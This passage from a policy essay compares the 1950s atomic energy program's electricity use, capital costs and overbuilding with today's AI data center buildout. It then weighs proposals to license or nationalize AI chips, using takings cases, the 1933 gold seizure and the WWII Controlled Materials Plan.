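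TIME magazine reported that the Portsmouth plant would use more electricity than New York City. Fifteen private power companies formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation to supply the plant. They planned two coal-fired power stations with a combined capacity of 2.2 million kilowatts, of which the Commission would use 1.8 million. The companies put in $20 million and set out to borrow $420 million from banks, insurers and pension funds.

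### Shares of the nation's electricity

According to the Census Bureau, the atomic energy program's annual electricity use rose from 3.8 billion kilowatt-hours in 1950 to 60.7 billion in 1956, while the whole country's use rose from 396 billion to 689 billion. The program's 1956 total works out to an average load of about 6.9 gigawatts.

| | Average load, gigawatts | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
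| Atomic energy program, 1950 | 0.4 | 1.0 percent |
| Atomic energy program, 1956 | 6.9 | 8.8 percent |
| Atomic energy program, 1970 | 2.2 | 1.2 percent |
| 403 large data centers, May 2024 to April 2025 | 9.4 | 1.8 percent |
| All data centers, forecast for 2030 | 74 | 11.8 percent |

The bureau refined its method in 1955 and began counting power that the Commission generated for itself, so the table may slightly overstate the growth between 1950 and 1956.

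*Dark Sun*, Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb (1995), gives a lower figure for 1957, 6.7 percent of the country's electricity. The Census figures for that year work out to 8.2 percent. Rhodes's figure implies that the Commission used only about 48 billion kilowatt-hours, rather than 58.9 billion. It may leave out the electricity the Commission generated itself, or cover only some of its plants. A larger national total cannot by itself explain the difference, because 58.9 billion kilowatt-hours is 6.7 percent of about 880 billion, more than the country used in any year before 1961.

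The table's figure for large data centers comes from a Harvard-led study of sites that very large technology companies use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* (2026) reports that these sites used 82 billion kilowatt-hours in twelve months. That was more than the atomic energy program used in 1956, but a much smaller share of U.S. electricity, because the country now uses over six times as much.

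Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that data centers of every kind will use 649 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, with a range from 9.5 to 15.3 percent of the national total. They base this on expected shipments of computing equipment, so a slump in orders would lower the estimate. Marshall reports in *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (2026) that the main estimate would be about a doubling. This implies that data centers now use about 325 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or roughly 7 percent of the country's electricity. Doubling that by 2030 would add an average load of about 37 gigawatts, or more than 9 gigawatts a year. Each year's growth would exceed the atomic energy program's entire load in 1956.

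Only part of this electricity is for AI, because data centers also run websites, store files and process payments. The 2024 edition of the same report estimated that servers with AI chips used more than 40 billion of data centers' 176 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023. AI's share of the country's electricity that year was therefore about 1 percent, the same as the atomic energy program's in 1950. If other uses stayed at their 2023 level, AI would use about 500 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, or 9 percent. The true figure is likely to be lower, because ordinary computing is growing too. Still, AI's share could plausibly rise from 1 percent to nearly 9 percent in seven years, and the atomic energy program's share rose by that much in six.

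Local shares can be much higher than national ones, and people sometimes confuse the two. A senior officer of the Manhattan Project claimed that wartime Oak Ridge had used one-seventh of the nation's electricity. *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, a study of the plant's power use, puts the share in August 1945 at about 0.9 percent and suggests the officer was thinking of the TVA's capacity. Oregon's figures should likewise not be read as national ones. Data centers' share of the state's electricity use rose from about 3 percent to about 23 percent in a decade, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026).

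No AI data center yet uses as much power as the biggest enrichment plant did. The Paducah plant drew 3,000 megawatts at its peak, according to the Department of Energy's *Paducah Background*. In September 2026 the computing equipment at Colossus 2, the largest AI data center then operating, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts.

### Capital as a share of the economy

Rhodes reports that the Commission's investment in its plants rose from $1.4 billion in 1947 to almost $9 billion by 1955, more than the combined capital investment of General Motors, U.S. Steel, Bethlehem Steel, Alcoa, DuPont and Goodyear. The new plants took more than 11 percent of the country's annual nickel production and 34 percent of its stainless steel.

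The $9 billion equaled about 2 percent of American economic output in 1955, but the Commission had built up that total over many years. The $7.6 billion increase between 1947 and 1955 was about 0.3 percent of output over the period. Even if the Commission had spent all of that increase from 1951 to 1955, the average would have been only 0.4 percent of output a year.

AI companies are spending much more than that, even as a share of the economy. Early in 2026 Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft told investors to expect about $650 billion of capital spending that year, or about 2 percent of American output. That total includes warehouses, ordinary cloud servers and buildings abroad, but it leaves out other companies that are also building AI data centers. If half of the $650 billion went into AI data centers in the United States, it would be about 1 percent of output, still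 more than twice the Commission's highest plausible average.

So the AI buildout is larger relative to the economy than the 1950s expansion was, but it probably still uses a smaller share of electricity. One reason is that AI chips are expensive for the amount of power they use. Two projects with the same electrical load, the original Portsmouth enrichment plant and Brookfield's Paducah campus, show the difference.

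| | Portsmouth enrichment plant, 1952 plan | Paducah AI campus, 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical load | 1.8 gigawatts | 1.8 gigawatts |
| Cost, including power plants | About $1.6 billion | Over $100 billion |
| Cost in 2026 dollars | About $20 billion | Over $100 billion |
| Cost as a share of one year's national output | 0.45 percent | About 0.3 percent |

Adjusted for inflation, the AI campus costs about five times as much as the enrichment plant did. But the economy has grown even more, so the enrichment plant took up a larger share of it. The AI buildout is larger overall because companies are building many such sites at once and will have to replace the chips within several years. The Portsmouth plant, by contrast, enriched uranium until 2001.

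In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission could build the whole industry for less than half a percent of national output a year. To own AI hardware on the scale the four companies plan, the government would have to spend about 2 percent a year, or roughly two-thirds of what the United States spends on defense.

### Overbuilding and the cutback of 1964

By the middle of 1952, before the Commission had finished building, its planned expansion exceeded the Defense Department's requirements, according to History Associates. The Commission first cut other parts of the weapons program, canceling a planned explosives factory in Illinois and putting a new plutonium workshop at Savannah River on standby. It went ahead with Portsmouth, which reached full operation in 1956.

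In his January 1964 State of the Union address, President Johnson announced that the government would cut production of enriched uranium by 25 percent and close four plutonium reactors. He ordered further cuts in April. The atomic energy program's electricity use, already below its 1956 peak, fell from 51.2 billion kilowatt-hours in 1963 to 19.7 billion in 1970.

The power stations were easier to reuse than the enrichment plants. Between 1963 and 1970, national electricity use grew by 630 billion kilowatt-hours, twenty times as much as the enrichment program gave up, so utilities should have had little trouble finding other customers. A diffusion plant could only enrich uranium. The Commission kept its three plants partly idle but in working order until orders for reactor fuel picked up.

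AI companies could rent their chips to other users more easily than the Commission could find another use for a diffusion plant. But they could not wait out a long slump as the Commission could, because chips lose value quickly. The buildings, transmission lines and power plants would last much longer, and a new owner might buy them cheaply.

### AI data centers at Portsmouth and Paducah

The enrichment sites have the land, water, and grid connections that a large data center needs. Paducah's load has fallen from 3,000 megawatts to about 10 since the plant closed in 2013. In July 2025 the Department of Energy named Paducah, Oak Ridge, Savannah River and the Idaho National Laboratory as places where it would invite private companies to build (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025).

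The plan for Portsmouth, which was not on the list, came out of a trade agreement with Japan that included $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for gas-fired power plants. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it was leasing part of the site to an affiliate of SB Energy, a subsidiary of Japan's SoftBank. SB Energy planned 10 gigawatts of data centers and at least 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation. It also agreed to pay for faster cleanup of the site, where decades of enrichment had left radioactive and other contamination. If the company builds everything it has announced, the campus will be able to draw more power than the whole atomic energy program used on average in 1956.

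Much of the campus may not be on federal land. In May SB Energy applied for a permit to build a 10-gigawatt complex on about 1,000 acres of nearby private land, mostly farmland. The company then said that 10 gigawatts was the total for the federal and private sites, and that it had not decided how to divide it between them, as Forster reports in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (2026). By November it had cut the private area in its application to less than 500 acres, partly to avoid a sensitive cultural site. Forster adds in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (2026) that workers were starting to level a small area. SB Energy expected to start building the first 800 megawatts before the end of the year and bring them into service in stages from 2028.

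The Paducah project is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) named Brookfield as the developer of the data centers. NextEra Energy would build and own 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. The campus would occupy about 785 acres of leased federal land, and the partners hoped to finish in 2031. At the time of the announcement, state regulators had yet to approve the power agreement, and Brookfield noted that it still had to negotiate and sign the final documents. The department has also chosen the engineering company Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center at Savannah River, according to the NNSA (2026), which runs the nuclear weapons program.

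These plans nearly reverse the 1952 arrangement at Portsmouth. The Commission owned the enrichment plant and the uranium and hired a company to run the plant, while private utilities owned the power stations. Under the new plans, private companies would own both the data centers and the power plants, and the government would own only the land under some of them.

As landlord, the department could still set conditions in a lease, such as reserving computing time for federal scientists or requiring the tenant to report what chips it had installed. So far it has said only that the Portsmouth campus could support research in fields such as fusion. It would have limited bargaining power there, because SB Energy has options to buy private land next door.

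### Who pays if demand falls short

In the 1950s taxpayers carried most of the risk. They paid for the enrichment plants directly and guaranteed much of the investment in power stations. The owners of the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation put up less than 5 percent of its initial capital. Lenders probably accepted so little equity because the main customer was the federal government. The U.S. Code allowed the Commission to sign power contracts of up to 25 years for its three enrichment sites and to pay cancellation costs out of any money Congress had given it. When the government later contracted for more electricity than it could use, as it did with the TVA in the 1980s, taxpayers paid for the unused capacity.

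At Portsmouth today, the risk falls first on private companies. SB Energy will build and own the data centers, and OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of capacity for 20 years. Nvidia will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and back some of its obligations to lenders and suppliers (Forster, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, 2026). That backing would help if OpenAI alone ran into trouble, but it would be less dependable in a general slump, because Nvidia's sales would fall too.

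Electricity customers could also lose money if a data center closes early. Utilities recover the cost of power lines over decades, so the utility may ask regulators to let it charge its other customers for the remainder. SB Energy has promised to prevent this by paying for $4.2 billion of new transmission and for its contracted power, whether or not it uses that power. The Commission's power contracts had similar terms, but the Treasury backed them. SB Energy's ability to keep its promise depends on its finances, which depend heavily on OpenAI paying rent into the late 2040s.

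Forecasts of electricity demand are no steadier than they were in the Commission's time. In July 2026 a research firm predicted that American data centers would need 194 gigawatts by 2035, 83 percent more than it had forecast the previous December (TechSpot, *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035*, 2026), which implies an earlier forecast of about 106 gigawatts. A gas plant takes years to build, so developers have to commit money based on estimates that can change this much in seven months.

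Local governments are taking a share of the risk too. On November 18, 2026, Pike County's commissioners approved a non-binding outline of terms with SB Energy, hours after negotiators finished it at 1:30 a.m. (Salley 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*). The published terms would exempt each data center building from property tax for 15 years (Pike County 2026). In return, the company would pay the county, its schools and other local bodies $1.5 billion.

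Most of that sum depends on how much the company builds. It would owe $120 million by September 2029 even if no building were operating. The rest would come from payments of about $5.4 million a year for each operating building:

17 buildings × 15 years × $5.41 million ≈ $1.38 billion

If SB Energy stopped after five buildings, these payments would come to about $406 million and the local total to about $526 million, roughly a third of the headline figure. The county would have fewer buildings to serve, but it could already have spent money on roads, schools and emergency services for a much larger campus.

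The federal government has less money at risk in the new projects than it had in enrichment, though it is still paying to clean up the old plants. The Energy Department expects to finish cleaning up Paducah in 2065, at a cost of about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). The work includes demolishing the enrichment buildings and treating a large plume of contaminated groundwater.

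## The civilian market and the chips already in private hands

The data centers planned for Portsmouth and Paducah would add to a large stock of chips that private companies already own. By the end of 2025, the largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI, mostly to companies that paid tens of thousands of dollars per chip. Fissionable material had hardly any private owners when Congress took title to it in 1946.

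### The argument from enriched uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium." Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument has five premises:

1. Chips are essential. Leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data.
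2. Chips are scarce, because making them takes intricate processes and enormous resources, as enrichment does.
3. Chips are physical, so officials can find and follow them in a way they cannot follow algorithms or data.
4. Only a few companies can make them, and much of the production is in Taiwan.
5. Compute largely determines what a model can do, as the quantity of fissile material influences the yield of a bomb.

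They conclude that governments should know where every high-end chip is and keep chips away from terrorists and small pariah states. Sellers would apply for a licence that named the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could skip the application if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centers, and officials would check that a company had scrapped the chips it declared obsolete.

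None of these measures gives the government title to the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose a "Manhattan Project" in which Washington would send chips to a desert compound to build AI far more capable than people. They expect that China would see the compound by satellite and sabotage or attack it. That objection would be weaker if the government took title to companies' chips and leased them back.

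Read literally, the comparison supports licensing rather than mandatory federal ownership. Licensing has governed enriched uranium since 1964, when Congress ended mandatory federal ownership. Someone who wants public ownership would also have to argue that licences and inspections would not be enough, which Hendrycks and colleagues do not do.

### How well the premises hold

The argument depends most on the premise about capability. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used to make a model and its scores on standard tests. Some of that correlation probably reflects the passage of time, because newer models use both more compute and better methods. Still, developers have found a steady relationship between compute and performance over a very wide range, and they keep spending as if it will continue.

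The compute needed for any particular result keeps falling. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that better algorithms and cheaper compute together cut the cost of a given capability about tenfold in a year. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train this year would cost $100 million next year and $10 million the year after. Bomb designers have never achieved comparable savings in enriched uranium. Keeping chips from a terrorist group would delay it, but the group could eventually reach the same capability with far fewer chips.

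A delay could still be valuable if people used it to fix software flaws or prepare for biological attacks. And whoever has the most compute will usually reach a new capability first. Ball also thinks regulators should concentrate on the most advanced developers, though he would have government-authorized private bodies certify them rather than rely on control of their hardware.

The comparison with bomb yield is weaker because there is no natural minimum below which officials can ignore chips. A few hundred grams of enriched uranium cannot make a bomb of any size, but a few chips can train a small model, and a few more can train a better one.

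Chips are scarce in that buyers have to wait for them. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for the text and code that AI models produce is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. But chips are not rare, since the industry sells more computing power every year and anyone in the United States with enough money may buy some. Scarcity also makes ownership more expensive for the government, which would have to pay the market price.

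The small number of chipmakers is a good reason to control new supply, but it does not help Congress take title to the chips, because most of the factories are abroad. Taiwan also does not make every AI chip. Huawei has built a data center in Inner Mongolia with its own Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The site is modest by American standards, but American ownership of chips would not affect it.

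The fact that chips are physical helps most against someone who has no chips and cannot rent any.

### The stock of chips

The main figures for the world's AI chips are as follows.

| | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips shipped | About 20 million | To the end of 2025 |
| Computing capacity | About 20 million H100-equivalents | To the end of 2025 |
| Share of compute that ended up in the United States | 72 percent | 2022 to 2026 |
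| Share that ended up in China | About 10 percent | 2022 to 2026 |
| Share owned by the five largest owners | 71 percent | End of 2025 |
| Growth in capacity | 2.6 times in a year | To 2026 |
| Useful life of a chip | Probably 3 to 6 years | |

All these figures come from Epoch AI, which works mainly from company accounts, customs records and analysts' reports. The number of chips and the number of H100-equivalents are close only because slower and faster chips happen to balance out. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, many of the underlying estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. To pay owners, a government would need a more accurate count than anyone now has.

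The developers that worry policymakers most use only a minority of this compute. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 31 percent of the world total. OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers. If the other four did the same, research and training at all five took up about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. Governments that took every chip to control that work would acquire six or seven times as much hardware as the work uses.

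The rest does ordinary commercial work. Google and Meta use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend videos, and cloud companies rent chips to many kinds of businesses. Epoch AI cannot tell which of these uses is largest because the companies do not publish the figures. Someone who favors broad government ownership can still reasonably answer that a company could switch these chips to training without buying anything.

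Ownership of the 20 million chips is concentrated enough that a government could reach 71 percent of the compute by dealing with the five largest owners. According to Epoch AI, four or five customers account for about half of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Many of the chips are also in a few places. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*, reports that just over 60 large sites, some still under construction, account for compute equal to about 27 percent of the world's deployed total.

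The big five's 71 percent share of the world's compute is the best reply to the claim that chips are too widespread to nationalize. But the other 29 percent came to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, as much as four data centers the size of Colossus 2. Some of it belongs to Chinese companies, and the rest to SpaceX, smaller cloud companies and many other buyers. If the government took only the big five's chips, developers could rent from these owners to avoid federal terms.

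Even the big companies' ownership of their chips is often complicated. Some data centers belong partly to outside investors through joint ventures, as Meta's planned Hyperion site will, and some companies have pledged their clusters as security for loans. A government that took the chips would need to work out how to divide the payment among the company, its partners and its lenders.

### When the government has to pay

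The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, but for many years it was not entirely clear how strictly that requirement applied to movable goods. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court settled most of the question.

A program from the 1940s let the Agriculture Department keep raisin prices up by making growers hand over part of their crop. Growers had to give up 47 percent in the 2002–03 season and 30 percent in the next. The government could sell the raisins abroad, give them to schools or dispose of them some other way, and growers shared whatever money was left. For one of the two seasons they received nothing. Marvin and Laura Horne, who grew and packed raisins in California, refused to hand theirs over. The department fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, and added a penalty of more than $200,000.

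The Court ruled for the Hornes and set aside the fine. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government must pay "when it takes your car, just as when it takes your home." The growers had lost possession of the raisins, title to them and the right to sell them, so the government had taken their property even though they kept a claim on any leftover money.

Roberts accepted that the government might have reduced the Hornes' income just as much by limiting how many raisins they could sell. Such a limit would not automatically have required payment. When the government only restricts what people do with their property, courts usually weigh the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the nature of the restriction, and owners seldom win. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer received nothing when the state banned beer, although the ban cut the value of his brewery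 from about $10,000 to $2,500.

The government would therefore have to pay if it took title to AI chips, but it could probably require licences, reports and inspections without paying. It could probably also ban certain large training runs without compensation, since the owners could still use their chips for other work.

When the government must pay for property it takes, owners normally receive what a willing buyer would have paid on the day of the taking, and usually not the profits they expected to make. During the Second World War, the Army requisitioned about 760,000 pounds of black pepper from a trading company that was holding it in hope of a higher price. The company asked for 22 cents a pound, but in *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), the Supreme Court awarded it the wartime price ceiling of less than 7 cents. If Congress had already capped the price of AI chips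 for some broader purpose, the government might be able to take them at that price. Courts would probably be less accepting of a cap that Congress had imposed only to make the chips cheaper to take.

If the government took the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent from Oracle or Amazon, it would pay the cloud companies for their hardware but might owe the developers nothing for their lost contracts. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire production for the year, and a customer called Omnia lost a valuable contract to buy steel plate below the market price. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government had taken the steel and not the contract, so it owed Omnia no compensation.

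The government could reduce the compensation it owes by taking fewer rights over the chips. Congress could claim title but let each company use its chips free of charge for as long as they worked, much as European utilities use fuel that belongs to Euratom. The company would lose little except the right to sell the chips or pledge them as collateral, so its compensation might be small, but the government would also gain little.

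### The price of the American stock

If the world's capacity grew 2.6-fold from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026. The American share, at 72 percent, would be about 36 million.

The value of an H100-equivalent depends on what the government takes along with the chip. Nvidia's revenue from computing products between February 2022 and October 2025 was about $264 billion, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's chips accounted for about two-thirds of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of that year, so buyers paid roughly

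$264 billion / 13.2 million ≈ $20,000 each.

This is slightly too low, because the revenue data end two months before the chip count does. But many of those chips are now several years old, and newer ones supply the same computing power for less, so $10,000 is a reasonable low estimate.

A chip also needs a server and a network. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the hardware cost of Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, at $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 per chip. If the government took whole data centers, it would also have to pay for buildings and power equipment. Amazon's New Carlisle data center in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, cost about $35 billion and had the computing capacity of roughly 700,000 H100s, or about $50,000 per H100 equivalent.

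The federal government spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, which gives the following comparison.

| Value of one H100-equivalent | Basis | Cost of 36 million | Share of a year's federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Half the average original price | $360 billion | 5 percent |
| $20,000 | Average original price of the chips | $720 billion | 10 percent |
| $35,000 | Chips and other hardware at 2025 prices | $1.26 trillion | 18 percent |
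| $50,000 | Complete data centers | $1.8 trillion | 26 percent |

The last figure is about as much as the government borrowed in 2025. The hardware would probably cost between the amounts in the first and third rows, because older equipment is worth less than its owners paid, but they would insist on prices that reflected the shortage. The government could borrow that much, and it would get valuable property in return. But if it paid $720 billion for chips that lost their value evenly over three to six years, it would lose $120 billion to $240 billion a year, less any rental income.

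The purchase would also soon cover only a small part of the market. If total capacity continued to grow 2.6-fold each year, companies would install as much new compute as the government had bought in

ln 2 / ln 2.6 ≈ 0.73 years,

or just under nine months. After two years the chips in the original purchase would make up about 15 percent of all the compute sold, even if every one of them still worked. Individual sites are growing even faster. The record for the largest AI data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

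Growth could slow. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that a faster buildout would require dramatic economic changes. The purchase might also frighten investors, who would wonder whether the government would take their next data center too. If growth fell to 50 percent a year, new installations would take about 20 months to match the chips the government had bought, which is still well within the working life of most of those chips.

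Because the stock is growing so fast, Congress could also get around the problem by leaving existing chips alone and taking title only to those that companies made or imported after a certain date. After two years at the current rate, the government would own about 85 percent of the American stock. It would still have to pay for the new chips. Companies would install about 58 million H100-equivalents in the United States in the first year, which would cost $580 billion at $10,000 each.

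To avoid paying compensation, Congress might allow companies to sell chips in the United States only if the government took title and the buyer paid for a lease lasting as long as the chip. The government made a similar argument in *Horne*, saying that the growers had accepted the raisin program by choosing to sell raisins. It cited an earlier case in which pesticide makers had to give up trade secrets in return for permission to sell their products. Roberts rejected the argument. "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack," he wrote, and selling them was not a special privilege that the government could grant on any terms it liked.

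A court would have to decide whether AI chips are more like pesticides or raisins. The Supreme Court has let the government require pesticide makers to give up trade secrets in order to sell their products, but it has not let the government take part of a raisin crop without compensation as a condition of selling the rest. The government might find it easier to impose conditions on new imported chips, because most advanced AI chips come from abroad and the Court has long held that nobody has a vested right to import goods.

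### Gold, 1933 to 1974

The United States once took title to gold that ordinary people owned throughout the country. Early in 1933, frightened depositors were withdrawing gold from banks. On April 5, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered people to deliver their gold coins, bullion and gold certificates (paper money that the Treasury had promised to redeem in gold) to the Federal Reserve or a member bank by May 1. A willful violator could receive a $10,000 fine and ten years in prison.

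Roosevelt exempted up to $100 per person in gold coins and certificates, rare coins held by collectors, and the gold that dentists, jewelers and manufacturers reasonably needed for their work. In December the Treasury Secretary withdrew the $100 allowance, but the exemptions for collectors and industry remained.

The exemption for industry did not undermine the policy, because the government wanted gold mainly for its role as money, and gold made into a tooth no longer had that role. A similar exemption for AI chips would be much harder to design because nearly every AI chip is industrial equipment, including those that developers use to train the most advanced models. A small allowance like Roosevelt's $100 would be easier to copy. Congress could exempt any owner with fewer than, say, 1,000 H100-equivalents, which would cover most hospitals, universities and small companies.

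People who surrendered gold received an equal dollar amount of other currency, at the official price of $20.67 an ounce. At the end of January 1934 Congress transferred the Federal Reserve's gold to the Treasury, and the next day Roosevelt raised the price to $35. Someone who had turned in $1,000 of gold the previous spring had given up 48.4 ounces, now worth $1,693. The Treasury gained about $2.8 billion from the change in price.

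A former owner, Nortz, surrendered $106,300 in gold certificates two weeks before the price increase. He sued for another $64,000, arguing that the gold behind them had been worth far more than the paper money he received. The Supreme Court ruled against him five to four in 1935, reasoning that he had lost nothing because he could not legally have kept the gold, exported it or sold it at the higher price. The government had in effect banned the gold market before it compensated owners. An owner of AI chips would have a stronger case if companies could still buy and sell chips freely up to the day of the taking.

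Compliance was uneven. According to official figures, about $570 million in gold coin was outside the Treasury and the Federal Reserve at the end of February 1933. Much of it came back in March, before Roosevelt's order, after the Federal Reserve threatened to list the people who had withdrawn gold and not returned it. About $287 million, roughly half the February total, was still missing in January 1934, when officials dropped it from their statistics. Some of these coins had been lost, melted down or taken abroad, and collectors legally held others, so the figure does not measure how many people broke the law.

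Prosecutors brought few cases. In one of the best known, Frederick Campbell, a New York lawyer, sued his bank in 1933 for refusing to return his 27 gold bars, and the government then charged him with breaking the rules. The case went badly for prosecutors at first because a federal judge found that only the Treasury Secretary, not Roosevelt, had the legal power to issue the order. The Secretary then issued his own order, and Campbell lost the gold.

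The missing coins hardly mattered to the policy because they made up only about 7 percent of the country's monetary gold. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury already held nearly all the rest, and Congress could acquire the Federal Reserve's share by passing a law and giving twelve regional banks new certificates. This supports the view that a government could take title to most AI chips by dealing with a few large owners and accepting that it would miss some of the others. But the regional banks were part of the government's own monetary system and had little reason to resist, while Amazon and Google would have shareholders to protect and a strong constitutional claim for payment.

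Gold was also a much better investment for the government than AI chips would be. The Treasury could store it cheaply, it never wore out, and the government raised its official price by 69 percent. Private companies' purchases also did not shrink the government's share of the total gold supply within months.

The rules lasted for four decades. In January 1961 President Eisenhower closed a remaining gap by forbidding Americans to hold gold abroad. In 1974 Congress restored the right to own gold, effective December 31, but the Treasury kept the gold it had taken. By then the United States no longer exchanged dollars for gold with foreign governments.

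## Allocating scarce inputs without owning them

Taking title to the country's AI chips could cost the government hundreds of billions of dollars. During the Second World War, officials decided who got the country's steel, copper and aluminum without buying the metal. The War Production Board, the civilian agency in charge of war industry, announced the rationing system, the Controlled Materials Plan, in November 1942. Mills still owned and sold their metal, but customers needed an allotment, a government-issued right to a stated quantity in a stated period.

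### More rights than metal

At first the government only ranked orders. Officials rated each contract by its importance to the war, and manufacturers had to fill the higher-rated orders first. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, explain why this failed. Officials could avoid blame for delays by giving all their contracts the top rating, A-1. Contractors, who could pass ratings on to their suppliers, had the same incentive. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, and it later added higher ratings.

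A rating gave a customer a place in the queue but did not guarantee any particular quantity of metal. If a mill can roll 1,000 tons in a month and has top-rated orders for 1,500, then 500 tons of top-rated orders will go unfilled that month. Customers who expect this will order early and ask for more than they need, which makes the queue longer.

The military also planned to buy more than the economy could produce. According to *Full Tide of War*, part of a 1946 official history, the services' programs for 1942 totaled about $60 billion, but the Board thought about $40 billion was feasible. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort ships.

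In 1942 the Board tried the Production Requirements Plan, under which manufacturers reported their orders and stocks and the Board told each one how much it could buy. This might have matched the rights to buy materials to the supply, but the Board did not have enough staff to judge some 10,000 large contractors plant by plant for a long list of materials. It also kept using priority ratings. The armed services disliked the plan because the Board, rather than the services, decided which of their contractors got metal.

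### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the Board, designed a simpler system around steel, copper and aluminum. Almost all military equipment needed at least one of them, so he expected that limiting the three metals would also limit demand for labor and other materials.

The process began with a bill of materials, which listed what a manufacturer needed to make one unit of a product, including metal lost as scrap. Manufacturers sent these lists to a claimant agency, a government body that requested metal for a group of users. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) names seven claimant agencies, including the War and Navy Departments, the Maritime Commission, which built merchant ships, and the Office of Civilian Supply. By August 1943 there were fourteen, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).

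For each quarter, the Board estimated the supply of each metal and the claimants submitted requests. A Requirements Committee that included the claimants then divided the supply. The following figures for steel are invented.

| Claimant | Requested, million tons | Allotted, million tons |
|---|---|---|
| War Department | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Navy | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Merchant shipbuilding | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Allies and other exports | 1.5 | 1.0 |
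| Civilian supply | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 13.0 | 10.0 |

Suppose the War Department wanted 15,000 tanks, which would take 600,000 tons of steel at 40 tons each. After the cut, it gives the tank program 500,000 tons, enough for 12,500 tanks. A contractor building 1,000 tanks receives an allotment of 40,000 tons. It keeps 30,000 and passes 10,000 to the company that makes the turrets. The turret maker then orders steel from a mill and quotes the allotment number.

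Each company can pass on only what it has received, so orders at the mills cannot exceed the 10 million tons that the committee divided. The department also needs the metals in the right proportions. If it has copper for only 11,000 tanks, the tank program cannot use the steel for the other 1,500.

Makers of general-purpose goods, such as bolts and electric motors, sold to too many customers for this chain to work, so they got their allotments directly from the Board. Anyone who cheated faced a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The plan started in April 1943 and became compulsory in July.

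### Results and faults

In the last quarter of 1943, claimants asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, and the Board expected a supply of 15.4 million. It allotted about 16.7 million, partly because it knew that agencies and contractors would not use everything they received. From this, the agencies gave their main contractors rights to 15.9 million tons, only about 3 percent more than the expected supply.

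Claimants padded their requests because they expected the Board to cut them. The office that distributed aluminum parts for aircraft overstated its needs for two quarters. A bill of materials made padding harder because the Board's staff could use it to check how much steel went into a tank, but they could not use it to check how many tanks the Army needed.

The plan took thousands of people to run (Gropman 1996, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*). Companies filed about 210,000 applications a year until the Board simplified the rules in 1944. Small users caused most of the work. In late 1943, 85 percent of steel applications accounted for only 10 percent of the tonnage.

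Balancing the supply of metals with demand did not prevent shortages of the parts made from them. A shipyard could have all the steel it needed and still wait for valves or motors, so in 1943 the Board set up a separate system to schedule production of scarce components.

Civilian needs often lost out. Donald Nelson, the Board's chairman, described "bitter fights" with the Army over tractors and spare parts for cars and washing machines. The Army wanted newspapers to stop printing comic strips to save paper. Nelson was not neutral, because the Army helped force him out in 1944. But the office responsible for general civilian needs received less than 1.5 percent of the carbon steel that year. Other agencies obtained metal for railways, farms and housing.

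Many historians credit the plan with the huge rise in American arms production in 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff disagree, because monthly figures show that munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and steel production the following March, as orders fell. Nelson also thought the plan came too late, since manufacturers already had their contracts and were looking for metal.

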